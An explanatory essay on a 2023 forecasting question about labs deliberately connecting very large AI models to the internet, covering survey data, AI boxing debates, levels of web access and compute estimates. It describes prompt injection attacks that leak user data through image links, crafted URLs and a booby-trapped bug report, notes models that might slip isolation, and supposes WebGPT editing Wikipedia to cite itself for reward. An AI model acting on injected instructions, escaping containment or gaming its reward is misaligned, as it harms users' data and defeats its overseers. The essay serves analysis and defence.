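# Connecting frontier-scale AI models to the internet: past cases and forecasts to 2040

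## The forecasting question and where it came from

By itself, a large AI model takes in text and produces text, and it affects the world only through the people who read its output. If its developer connects it to the internet, it can also look things up, send requests to websites and, with the right tools, fill in forms, run code on remote machines or write to strangers. Developers decide whether to connect each model they train, and people who worry about very capable AI have argued for at least fifteen years about what developers will choose.

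In December 2023 the argument became a forecasting question, which is a question about a future event with a deadline, so that a forecaster can give a probability and others can check it later. The question was, roughly, whether any AI lab would choose to connect a model much larger than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, to the internet.

The question appears in "Long list of AI questions". David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research developed the list, Nuño Sempere of Shapley Maximizers completed it, and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded it. Sempere (2023), *AI safety forecasting questions*, the copy on his own website, gives the funder's aim as more accurate models of future AI progress. That copy and the forum version on GreaterWrong (2023), a mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum, are both dated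 6 December 2023, when the first of the question's deadlines was already close.

### The wording

The question is the third of 77 consecutive items labelled "AI Governance survey". It is about whether any lab will "deliberately connect" a very large model to the internet. The sizes are "1/2/5 OOMs more compute than GPT-4", and the deadlines are "by 2025/2030/2040". According to a note after the question, a "resolution council" decides in case of ambiguities.

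The item has three stars, the list's mark for highest importance, and the tag FT, for forecasting tournament. In a tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same questions and are scored once the answers are known. Other three-star items are tagged for back-of-the-envelope estimates, longer research projects or data gathering, and some have the tag UF, for questions that look like forecasts but that nobody could settle with reasonable effort. Sempere calls the boundary between FT and UF "fairly arbitrary", and this item is quite near it. The list does not define "connect" or "deliberately". It does define a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time, but that definition does not apply here because the item's wording is "any lab".

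The council was supposed to be a group of people who would fill such gaps by giving a considered, subjective ruling where no outside source settles the matter. It was a proposal in 2023, when Sempere described what would become resolvable "if you had a resolution council willing to go through the effort". Anyone answering the question today has to make that kind of ruling as well as a forecast.

### Compute, FLOP and orders of magnitude

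Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its output improves. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). Sempere counts each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers as one FLOP, however many digits the computer stores for them. Subtracting two 64-bit numbers therefore counts the same as subtracting two 8-bit numbers, although the 8-bit subtraction is far less work for a chip.

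A FLOP count is a total number of operations, and it is easy to confuse with the rate that chip makers quote, FLOP per second. A hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would perform 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). A thousand of these chips running for a hundred days would perform 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP if they were never idle, though real chips are idle some of the time.

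An *order of magnitude*, or OOM, is a factor of ten. If C is a model's training compute, the number of OOMs by which it exceeds GPT-4 is

log₁₀(C / C of GPT-4).

The thresholds of 1, 2 and 5 OOMs correspond to 10, 100 and 100,000 times GPT-4's compute. The second threshold is therefore 10 times the first, but the third is 1,000 times the second. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4's compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would place the thresholds near 2 × 10^26, 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

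### Three questions or nine

The slashes can be read in two ways. The sizes and dates could pair up in order, giving three questions (1 OOM by 2025, 2 OOMs by 2030, 5 OOMs by 2040), or every size could pair with every date, giving nine. The table shows the three in-order pairs in bold.

| Training compute relative to GPT-4 | By 2025 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM more (10 times) | **matched pair** | grid only | grid only |
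| 2 OOMs more (100 times) | grid only | **matched pair** | grid only |
| 5 OOMs more (100,000 times) | grid only | grid only | **matched pair** |

Other items in the list favour the grid. The next one combines three governments (US, EU, China) with the same three dates, and there would be little reason to ask only about the US by 2025, the EU by 2030 and China by 2040. Another, on deceptive alignment (roughly, a model behaving well in training while holding other goals), combines three dates with four sizes, from 0.1 to 100 times GPT-4's compute, so the dates and sizes cannot be paired one to one.

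Still, two things support the matched reading. The sizes rise with the dates, as they would if someone had picked a plausible size for each year. The full grid also includes 5 OOMs by 2025, or 100,000-fold growth in about two years, and the answer to that is nearly obvious. Filling in the whole grid is still the practical choice, because the three matched pairs are its diagonal, so a forecaster who has all nine numbers has answered both versions.

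The grid also gives a quick way to find errors in someone else's forecast, whatever one thinks about AI. A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute also has more than 10 times, and anything that happens by 2030 has happened by 2040. So probabilities can't fall from left to right along a row or rise from top to bottom in a column. If a forecaster gives 90% to 2 OOMs by 2030, then 1 OOM by 2030 and 2 OOMs by 2040 must each get at least 90%.

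This check treats "1 OOM more" as at least ten times GPT-4's compute. The words "at least" aren't in the item, but without them only a model with exactly ten times GPT-4's compute would count, and no lab would hit that figure.

"By 2025" is the more awkward phrase because it could mean the start or the end of the year. One compute question elsewhere in the list specifies "by Jan 1st" of each year and another "by end of" the year, but this question specifies neither. The first deadline was therefore either thirteen or twenty-five months after publication. Training runs were growing fast, so the extra twelve months could determine the entry in the top left cell.

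### The companion items

Item 4 of the same run, which has two stars, is whether the US, the EU or China will ban "connecting models over a certain size to the internet" by 2025, 2030 or 2040. The item does not specify the size. Items 3 and 4 belong together in a forecast because a ban that developers obeyed would make a yes to item 3 less likely, at least for labs under that government.

A second companion question does specify a size. It is about how much the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 would fall if the EU or the US passed a rule against connecting to the internet any model with more than five times GPT-4's training compute. Five times is about 0.7 OOM, which is below the lowest threshold in item 3, so the rule would cover every model that item 3 is about. A follow-up question is about how much each $1 million spent on lobbying would raise the chance that the EU passes the law by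 2028. Arb and Sempere evidently treated such a rule as something a funder might try to secure through lobbying.

### The survey behind the question

The label "AI Governance survey" refers to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Many items in the run quote it with page numbers. Its purpose was to find out which safety practices experts already agreed on. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It uses "AGI labs" to mean the companies with the stated goal of building AGI (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic), plus Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

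Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 92 experts from labs, universities, think tanks and elsewhere were invited to take the survey, and 51 responded. It had 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should...", 20 of them optional, which respondents rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement.

Only one of the 50 statements mentions the internet. Statement 4 in the paper's Appendix B, "Safety restrictions", begins "AGI labs should establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment". Its examples are restrictions on who can use the model, how they can use it, and "whether the model can access the internet". The only other relevant statement is number 33, "Model containment", which is that labs should "contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities", for example by boxing or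 air-gapping. Air-gapping means running a computer with no network link to the outside, and boxing is the broader idea of shutting an AI in.

| Response (51 experts) | Safety restrictions | Model containment |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 82.4% | 52.9% |
| Somewhat agree | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| Total agreement | 98.0% | 80.4% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Somewhat or strongly disagree | 0.0% | 5.9% |
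| Don't know | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Mean score (−2 to 2) | 1.80 | 1.33 |

The 98% who agreed were endorsing "appropriate" restrictions, with internet access given only as an example of something a lab might restrict. Someone who thinks every model should browse the web, with a filter on which sites it can reach, could strongly agree, so the figure doesn't show support for keeping large models offline. The containment statement is stricter, and agreement with it was below the survey's average. It covers only models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as sufficient. Schuett and colleagues concede that they kept the statements abstract and gave no timing, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period just before AGI.

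The survey is also weak evidence about what labs would go on to do. It asked what labs should do, and respondents answered for themselves, not for their employers. None of the 33 who let the paper print their names gave OpenAI as an affiliation, though some of the 18 who stayed anonymous may have worked there. The 25 respondents from AGI labs scored safety restrictions higher than the academics or the civil society respondents did (1.92, against 1.82 and 1.64) and scored containment lower (1.25, against 1.45 and 1.36). The differences were not statistically significant on either statement, but with groups of 25, 11 and 11, only large ones would have been. The survey does show that in spring 2023 hardly any expert thought a lab should release a powerful model without any restrictions on its use.

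Most items in this run of the list simply turn the survey's "labs should do X" into "what proportion of leading labs will do X by 2025/2030/2035?" Item 3 is a looser conversion. It seems to be based on the last example in the brackets, since no other statement comes close, though the list does not say so. Schuett and colleagues write of "powerful models", while Item 3 specifies model size by training compute, which an outsider can at least try to estimate. However, a very large model is not necessarily very capable, and a small one may be.

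### Why internet access

A lab controls many things about a model, including whether it is connected to the internet. That choice got its own three-star question because of an older debate about AI boxing.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online companion to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall the debate over this question some fifteen years earlier. Sceptics argued that there was no need to worry, because anyone who built an advanced machine intelligence would surely isolate it physically and digitally and let it talk only to trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers.

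Yudkowsky and Soares replied that a perfect box for an AI is easy to build but useless. If the computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is allowed near them, the AI will harm no one, but it will not cure cancer either. People build such a system to get something out of it, and any output is a channel through which it affects the world. Suppose that the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and that it gives her the design for a technology no human could have invented. Alice will then be carrying out steps she doesn't fully understand, and the AI will in effect be acting physically through her. The argument holds even if the AI never deceives her.

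Yudkowsky also thinks that a clever enough AI could talk its way out. He once played the AI in a private chat and persuaded the person playing the gatekeeper, who had $20 at stake, to let him out. One game between two humans is weak evidence, and the Alice argument deserves more weight.

If it is right, though, it counts against item 3 as well as against the box. A model with no internet connection but a hundred million users has a hundred million people in Alice's position. The ability to send web requests would then not separate safe models from dangerous ones.

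But a model connected to the internet doesn't need Alice. It can act at its own speed with no person in between, and several of the list's warning signs require a network: a model sending out unauthorised copies of itself, breaking into other computers to build a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under one controller), or stealing money by hacking. Internet access is also practical to forecast because developers normally advertise it when they add it to a product, whereas nobody outside the company can easily tell how well it has "contained" a model. So item 3 is better read as a sign of how cautious labs are than as a measure of danger.

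The 2023 list still included boxing as a possibility. Item 29 is about what proportion of leading labs will have a policy of boxing models they consider sufficiently dangerous, and item 30 is about whether any major government will require boxing for models above a certain size. Yudkowsky and Soares now find the idea "rather quaint". "Labs are making every effort to hook their AIs to the internet," they write, and they give two reasons. The first is that an assistant that can read a customer's email and search the web earns more than one that can't. They point to Microsoft and Apple, which were already pushing AI that sees people's email, photos and calendars. The second is that a company that held back would lose ground to a less careful competitor.

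Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a strong thesis about the danger of AI, and their phrase "every effort" reflects that advocacy. But their point about money doesn't depend on their views on superintelligence, and it is the best reason in the older debate to expect a yes to item 3. It is also compatible with the view of the 80% of experts who favoured containment, because those experts were discussing models past some threshold of danger, while Yudkowsky and Soares were describing the products that companies sell now. The two views conflict only if a lab decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold. If that happens at all, it will more likely be with models towards the bottom of the grid than with those at the top.

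### Published forecasts

The list contains only questions, and no published probability for item 3 seems to exist. Sempere recommended Manifold, a public prediction market, for the tournament questions, with Metaculus, a forecasting platform that averages its users' estimates, as an alternative. Neither appears to have carried this question. There also appears to be no forecast from Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of forecasters with strong records, or from Arb Research itself.

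This is a bit surprising, because the funder had paid for AI forecasts before. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews forecasts on 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved, enough to start judging how good the forecasts were. Item 3 has no crowd estimate to start from or dispute, so a forecaster has to estimate the probability by breaking the question into parts.

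## Deciding what counts as a deliberate connection

Most disputes over item 3 will be about the word "connect". OpenAI's customers can have its models search saved copies of web pages, open live ones, click through websites or run programs on a networked machine, and any of these could reasonably be described as connecting a model to the internet. Four questions settle most cases: what the model can reach, who made the connection, whether the developer meant to make it, and at what stage of the model's life it happened. The first three come from the item's wording ("connect", "any lab", "deliberately"). The fourth is needed because the item has no condition about release, so a model that browses the web only during training might count.

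### What the model can reach

| Level of access | What the model can do | What it can change in the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Produce text for a person or program to use | Nothing directly |
| Search-index access | Query a search engine's stored copy of the web | Nothing on the websites, though whoever runs the index sees the queries |
| Fetching live pages | Request pages from websites as it works | Usually only the site's logs, but some sites treat a request as an instruction |
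| Acting on live sites, as a browsing agent | Choose its own clicks, keystrokes and form entries | Whatever a visitor, or the account it is using, can change: posts, orders, messages |
| Running code with an open network connection | Write and run programs that contact other machines | Roughly what a programmer at that machine could |

*Live internet access* means any of the bottom three rows. In all three, the model's requests reach other people's websites or machines while it is running.

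"No access" describes a model's tools and doesn't guarantee that data can't leak. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, described how an attacker who slipped instructions into a ChatGPT conversation could get the model to write an image link with private data in its address. Displaying the image then sent the data to the attacker's server. To fix this, OpenAI had ChatGPT check whether an image was safe before displaying it. A model with no tools could leak data this way, but a judge should still record it as having no access because it only wrote text.

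Search-index access is the level that outsiders are most likely to get wrong, because a product's name doesn't reliably show whether it contacts live websites. The "Fetch" operation in Amazon's cloud web search service returns a page from Amazon's own cache by default and never contacts the website, according to AWS's *Web Search*. OpenAI's equivalent has live access by default, which lets the more capable models open pages and search within them, but customers can change one setting to restrict it to cached and indexed content, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. The judge therefore needs to know the default. The companies evidently think the boundary matters, since OpenAI presents its offline search as a product for organisations that want stricter control over web access.

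The agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, belongs one level above page-fetching. The model "takes actions, clicks, and keystrokes inside your browser", according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It works with the same context and data as the user, so it can place orders or send email from accounts the user is logged in to.

Whether Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can reach the internet depends on the stage of the task and the customer's settings. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* covers the version that runs on OpenAI's servers. Setup scripts have full internet access while they install software, but the connection closes before the model takes over unless the customer has chosen to leave it open. OpenAI illustrates the danger of access with a bug report that contains a hidden command. When a customer asks Codex to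 fix the bug, Codex runs the script in the report, which sends the message attached to the latest code change to an attacker's server. To reduce the risk, customers can limit the agent to a list of sites or to the types of request used for reading websites.

With both limits on, an agent that runs code may be able to affect less than a browsing agent logged in to someone's bank account. The order of the five levels therefore reflects reach in general and is an unreliable guide to danger in a given case. The judge should record what the model could do with the filters in place.

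### Why a request that only reads can have effects

Every web request has a method, which labels the kind of request it is. GET requests a page, and POST normally sends something for the site to act on, such as a completed form. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, part of a standard reference for web programmers, defines a method as safe if it doesn't alter the state of the server, and counts GET as safe. If sites follow this definition, a model limited to reading pages with GET can't change anything on them.

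OpenAI faced this question in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser. WebGPT could not fill in forms. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave the example that a model able to do so could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source and then cited it. The model could have stumbled on this trick in training even if no one had demonstrated it, and training would probably have reinforced it, because the model earned rewards for answers that people liked. They judged the risk of real-world side effects from WebGPT to be very low, since it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links.

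But when OpenAI announced the system, it wrote that following existing links "can have side-effects". This is because the safety of GET is only a convention, which each website's programmers can choose to ignore and a visitor cannot enforce. An older version of the web's technical standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, acknowledges that nobody can ensure a GET request has no side-effects, and that some sites "consider that a feature".

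In May 2005, Google's Web Accelerator deleted some users' data. The program loaded the pages behind links before the user clicked on them, to make browsing feel faster. Customers of 37signals, a small software company, reported that pages in its Backpack organiser were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the 37signals blog Signal v. Noise, explained that the program was in effect clicking every link on the page, including those labelled "delete this", and bypassing the "Are you sure?" box. eWeek also reported complaints about deleted accounts. In the comments under the blog post, one reader wrote that Web Accelerator had deleted sales leads from his company's database, and another that he couldn't use his webmail because the program kept following the sign-out link.

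Web Accelerator had no goals, but it destroyed people's work by reading pages. The example is weaker than it looks as a warning about WebGPT, because the dangerous links were mostly behind logins. Web Accelerator reached them by running in the browsers of logged-in users. 37signals thought public pages were hard to damage this way. A research browser with no accounts would find few working "delete" links, which supports the low estimate from Nakano and colleagues. The warning is much stronger for an agent like Atlas.

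Reading a page can also send information out, even if the website is well built. The site receives the exact address the visitor requested, and that address can contain a message. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address that ends in "collect?data=" followed by something private. If an attacker tricks a model into loading it, the attacker can read the private part in the site's logs. A list of trusted sites helps only partly, because a trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere. OpenAI's agents therefore load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, which can't see any user's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning first. Searches can also send information out, and OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt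 injection* describes the same check on searches by Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

WebGPT had a similar built-in limit, because it followed links and didn't write its own addresses. A model that can write its own addresses can send a message to any server using only GET requests.

Fetching live pages counts as connecting a model to the internet, even though it is the weakest form of live access. Nakano and colleagues described their own system as having "live access to the web". They noted that a capable enough model might go from reading to acting, and they wanted the burden of proving web access safe to increase as models improve.

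### Who made the connection

A model's developer could put it online, and so could a customer using an API, the interface by which outside software uses a company's model. An outside researcher or government evaluator could do it for a test. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can download them and attach any tools they like without the developer knowing.

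Commercial products often involve more than one party. OpenAI's search tool stays off until the customer adds it, and according to the version of OpenAI's *Web search* guide for people building agents, asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn it on. Although the customer makes the final choice, the connection counts as OpenAI's because OpenAI built and runs everything the customer switches on.

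The Copilot coding agent from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is a less clear case. GitHub runs the agent behind a firewall with a recommended list of permitted sites. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced an update that made it easier for customers to add sites, drop the recommended list or disable the firewall. GitHub chose the original connection, and some of its customers have widened it. If another company trained the model, that company made neither choice, and a customer who disables the firewall reveals nothing about how cautious the model's developer is. Item 3 is mainly useful as a sign of caution, so the choice to look for is the developer's own, even though the words "any lab" could also cover a lab that connects another lab's model.

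A simple test is to find out who wrote the software that sends the requests. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes a connection made by outside researchers, who built an agent on the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images and ran it on live websites. They noticed that it could generate harmful actions, so they checked each action by hand before allowing it.

The test needs one exception, for a developer that knows about a particular connection in advance and agrees to it. That developer has made a choice, even if someone else wrote the software. Knowing in general that some customers will build browsing tools isn't enough. Otherwise the word "deliberately" would rule nothing out, because every model sold through an API would count as connected from its first day on sale.

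### Whether the developer meant to

Browsing that a company advertises as a feature is clearly deliberate. Internet access that a company builds but leaves off by default because of the risks, as OpenAI does with Codex in the cloud, is deliberate too. When Codex runs on a customer's own computer, it asks for approval before running a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Having a person approve each command makes the connection safer, but it still counts as deliberate because OpenAI designed it.

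There are two common ways for a model to get online without the developer intending it. Engineers may leave a route open in a test they believe is isolated, or the model may find an unauthorised way around isolation that seemed sound. The consequences can be worse than those of any product feature, but neither case shows that the developer was willing to connect the model.

The judge has to assess whether the connection was deliberate, not whether everything the model later did with it was. In OpenAI's bug report example, the customer wanted Codex to have network access but didn't want it to send anything to an attacker, so the connection was deliberate even though the leak was accidental. Suppose instead that a developer lets a model download software from one approved site, and the model finds a way through that site to the rest of the internet. The developer meant to allow access only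 to that site, so the judge should record only that level of access.

A company's intentions are hard to prove from outside. Documents it wrote before an incident are better evidence than its explanation afterwards, and what its staff did when they found the open route to the internet may be better still. If they left it open, the connection was deliberate from that day on.

### The stage at which it happened

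A model can go online during training, during tests, when the company's staff use it, or after release. WebGPT had live web access both during training and when answering questions afterwards. OpenAI described the training access as a new risk in its own right, and Nakano and colleagues wanted their rising burden of proof to apply "even at train time". This makes sense if the worry is what a model might do online, because a model in training has been tested less than a released one and may behave less predictably.

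Forecasters have little evidence about connections made before a model's release. A company has to tell customers that a product can browse the internet, but it doesn't have to disclose what its training runs can connect to. Any count of pre-release connections will therefore be too low, by an amount that outsiders can't estimate well.

### The strict reading and the loose reading

Item 3 fixes two of the four checks by requiring that a lab make the connection and that it do so deliberately. It leaves the level of access and the stage open, so strict and loose readings differ on those two.

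Under the *strict reading*, the developer deliberately gives the model live internet access in a release that people outside the company can use.

Under the *loose reading*, the developer deliberately gives the model any access from a search index upwards, at any stage from training onwards.

Two other questions in the 2023 list help show what should count as a connection. One is about the first time someone connects an AI "up to Google search" because the AI asked them to. Here, "connecting" includes giving an AI access to a search engine, which favours the loose reading. The other is about the first credible report of an AI buying something online as a step towards a larger goal. Sempere lists that as a separate event, which suggests that item 3 doesn't require a model to act on websites. A reading that accepted only browsing agents would therefore be too strict.

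Neither clue is decisive, since both come from other questions. The strict reading is better for a single published forecast because outsiders can check it. The loose reading is closer to what worries people about powerful models, and it includes connections that may never become public.

The table applies both readings to six cases that are likely to cause arguments.

| Case | Strict reading | Loose reading |
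|---|---|---|
| A chatbot receives search results that a user pastes in | No | No |
| An API model's tool calls run on the customer's machine, using the customer's software | No | No |
| Only users have connected an open-weight model | No | No |
| A government evaluator gives a model live web access | No | Yes, if the developer agreed to it |
| Engineers leave a test environment online by mistake | No | No |
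| A developer releases a model with live access to selected organisations only | Yes | Yes |

When a person pastes text into a model, that person does the searching and decides what the model sees. OpenAI suggests pasting text into ChatGPT to people whose offline search can't reach a page. The ruling changes if the developer's software writes the queries from the conversation and inserts the results automatically. That is search-index access, which counts as a connection under the loose reading if the results come from a stored copy.

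Tool calls are the most contestable of the six. The model produces a short piece of structured text, such as a request to open a certain page, and the customer's program carries out the request and sends the result back. The developer trained the model to produce these requests, charges for every one, and knows what customers will do with them, so someone could argue that the connection is deliberate. But the developer would have done the same things if the customer had attached a calculator instead. If the developer wrote the program that runs on the customer's machine, as OpenAI did with Codex, the answer becomes yes under both readings as long as the program gives the model live access.

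Publishing a model's weights is a different decision from connecting the model to the internet, even though the developer can't undo the release and may expect users to connect the model within hours. But many developers of open models also run their own chat service. If that service lets the model fetch live pages, the developer has connected it, regardless of what others do with the downloaded weights.

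Whether the government evaluator's test counts as a deliberate connection depends on its agreement with the developer. A developer that hands over an unreleased model for a test it knows will use the live web has chosen to let that model go online. This counts under the loose reading but not the strict one, because a test isn't a release. If the evaluator buys access to a public model and attaches a browser without asking the developer, it is in the same position as any other customer, and the connection doesn't count under either reading.

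The test environment left online by mistake doesn't count as a deliberate connection under either reading, however much damage follows, so a forecaster who thinks such accidents are likely shouldn't raise the probability of item 3 because of them. But a developer might decide after an accident that the model works better with access, and keep the connection in later tests. Those tests would count under the loose reading.

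The limited release passes even the strict reading because the wording doesn't specify how many people must have access. Fifty companies using a model on the live web are outsiders, and any of them could confirm what it can reach. A judge who insisted on a release to the general public would be adding a condition, and an awkward one, since developers may well offer their largest models to only a few customers.

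Every case that counts under the strict reading also counts under the loose one, so in any cell of the grid, the probability under the loose reading must be at least as high as under the strict reading.

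## Deciding whether a model is large enough

Item 3 covers only models trained with at least ten times GPT-4's compute, so a judge who accepts that a lab deliberately connected a model must still find out how much compute was used to train it. Few developers still publish this figure, and OpenAI never published it for GPT-4. Most public figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development.

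Epoch estimates training compute in two main ways. It either calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text, or works from the number of chips the developer used and how long it used them. When a developer has revealed too little for either method, Epoch infers compute from test scores, which is much less reliable.

### Counting from parameters and text

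A language model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter takes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The rule in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, follows from this:

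training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer goes through the text more than once, the tokens count again each time.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, after training it on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3's training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule can also give the number of training tokens from the compute and the parameter count. Epoch estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

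The most common mistake is to use the wrong parameter count. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion overestimates its compute twentyfold, which could move the model up a row in the grid.

Epoch prefers this method when it has the details, because the other one requires a guess about how hard the chips were working.

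### Counting from chips and time

The second formula is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's *peak speed* is the most operations it can do per second, and its *utilisation* is the share of that speed it achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Utilisation is also the hardest input to find. A study of what drives compute growth found estimates for just 22 of the models in Epoch AI's sample. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Its earlier guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, lists reported values ranging from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. In an analysis of companies that trained on Nvidia's H800 chip, Epoch AI assumed only 15–35%.

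The two methods give similar results for GPT-3. Training took roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia V100 chips, according to the trade magazine R&D World. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so 3 million hours at full speed would be 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, the total is about 3.4 × 10^23, which is 7% above the figure from the first method. The match may be partly circular, since people sometimes calculate utilisation from an operation count they already have.

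Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the model that matters most here. Epoch AI lists it as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, with a release date of February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported that xAI had probably trained it on a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and R&D World gave a total of around 200 million chip-hours. That would be 2,000 hours per chip, or 83 days. An H100 does about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic is:

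(2 × 10^8 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed

| Utilisation | Grok 3's training compute |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.6 × 10^26 |

Epoch's published estimate is higher, at 4.6 × 10^26, and is based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. Reaching that figure with 200 million chip-hours would require utilisation of about 65%, which is more than one would expect from Epoch's own guides. xAI may have used more chip-hours than R&D World reported, or it may have done some of the work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. Musk also said that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took ten times as much compute for Grok 3 as for Grok 2. Epoch estimates Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25, which would put Grok 3 at about 3 × 10^26.

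A judge will probably use Epoch's figure because it is published and comes from specialists, but simple arithmetic on the public numbers gives a figure about a third lower.

### Inferring compute from test scores

For closed models with no public details, Epoch estimates compute from scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance). It uses models whose compute it knows to fit a curve for each benchmark, showing how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the closed model's score, and takes the median across the benchmarks.

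Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

These errors also have a predictable direction. The method assumes that a model performs about as well for its compute as the models used to fit the curve. A large model that performs worse than its developer hoped will therefore look smaller than it is, and a newer model with better algorithms will look larger. For this reason Epoch didn't use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra computation raises their scores.

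### The thresholds in FLOP

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a figure that depends on second-hand reports about the hardware. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives one such report, based on leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, so running that many at full speed for 95 days would give 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's figure corresponds to using about a third of that capacity.

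The table rounds GPT-4 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP and adds the lines that matter in law or in the 2023 list.

| Line | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| The list's proposed ban on connecting models | 10^26 | 5 | 0.7 |
| US lines | 10^26 | 5 | 0.7 |
| **Item 3, 1 OOM** | 2 × 10^26 | 10 | 1 |
| **Item 3, 2 OOMs** | 2 × 10^27 | 100 | 2 |
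| **Item 3, 5 OOMs** | 2 × 10^30 | 100,000 | 5 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two legal thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose AI with systemic risk, which includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework, a set of federal export rules, used 10^26 FLOP to define "controlled models". The US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, uses the same threshold.

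The legal thresholds are of limited help in judging item 3, because all of them are below its lowest threshold. A model that a developer reports to European regulators as above the EU threshold could still be half the size of GPT-4. A developer's treating a model as covered by California's act is stronger evidence of size, but the model might still need to be twice as large to count. The EU threshold may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it because tens of models were about to pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

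### Where individual models fall

The last column of this table shows what happens to each model's placement if the estimate for either that model or GPT-4 is too high or too low by a factor of two.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | OOMs above GPT-4 | Side of the 1-OOM line after one twofold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.28 | Still below |
| GPT-4.5, from test scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.51 | Still below |
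| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0.88 | Could be either |
| GPT-4.5, if ten times GPT-4 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.00 | Could be either |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.36 | Still above |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.40 | Still above |

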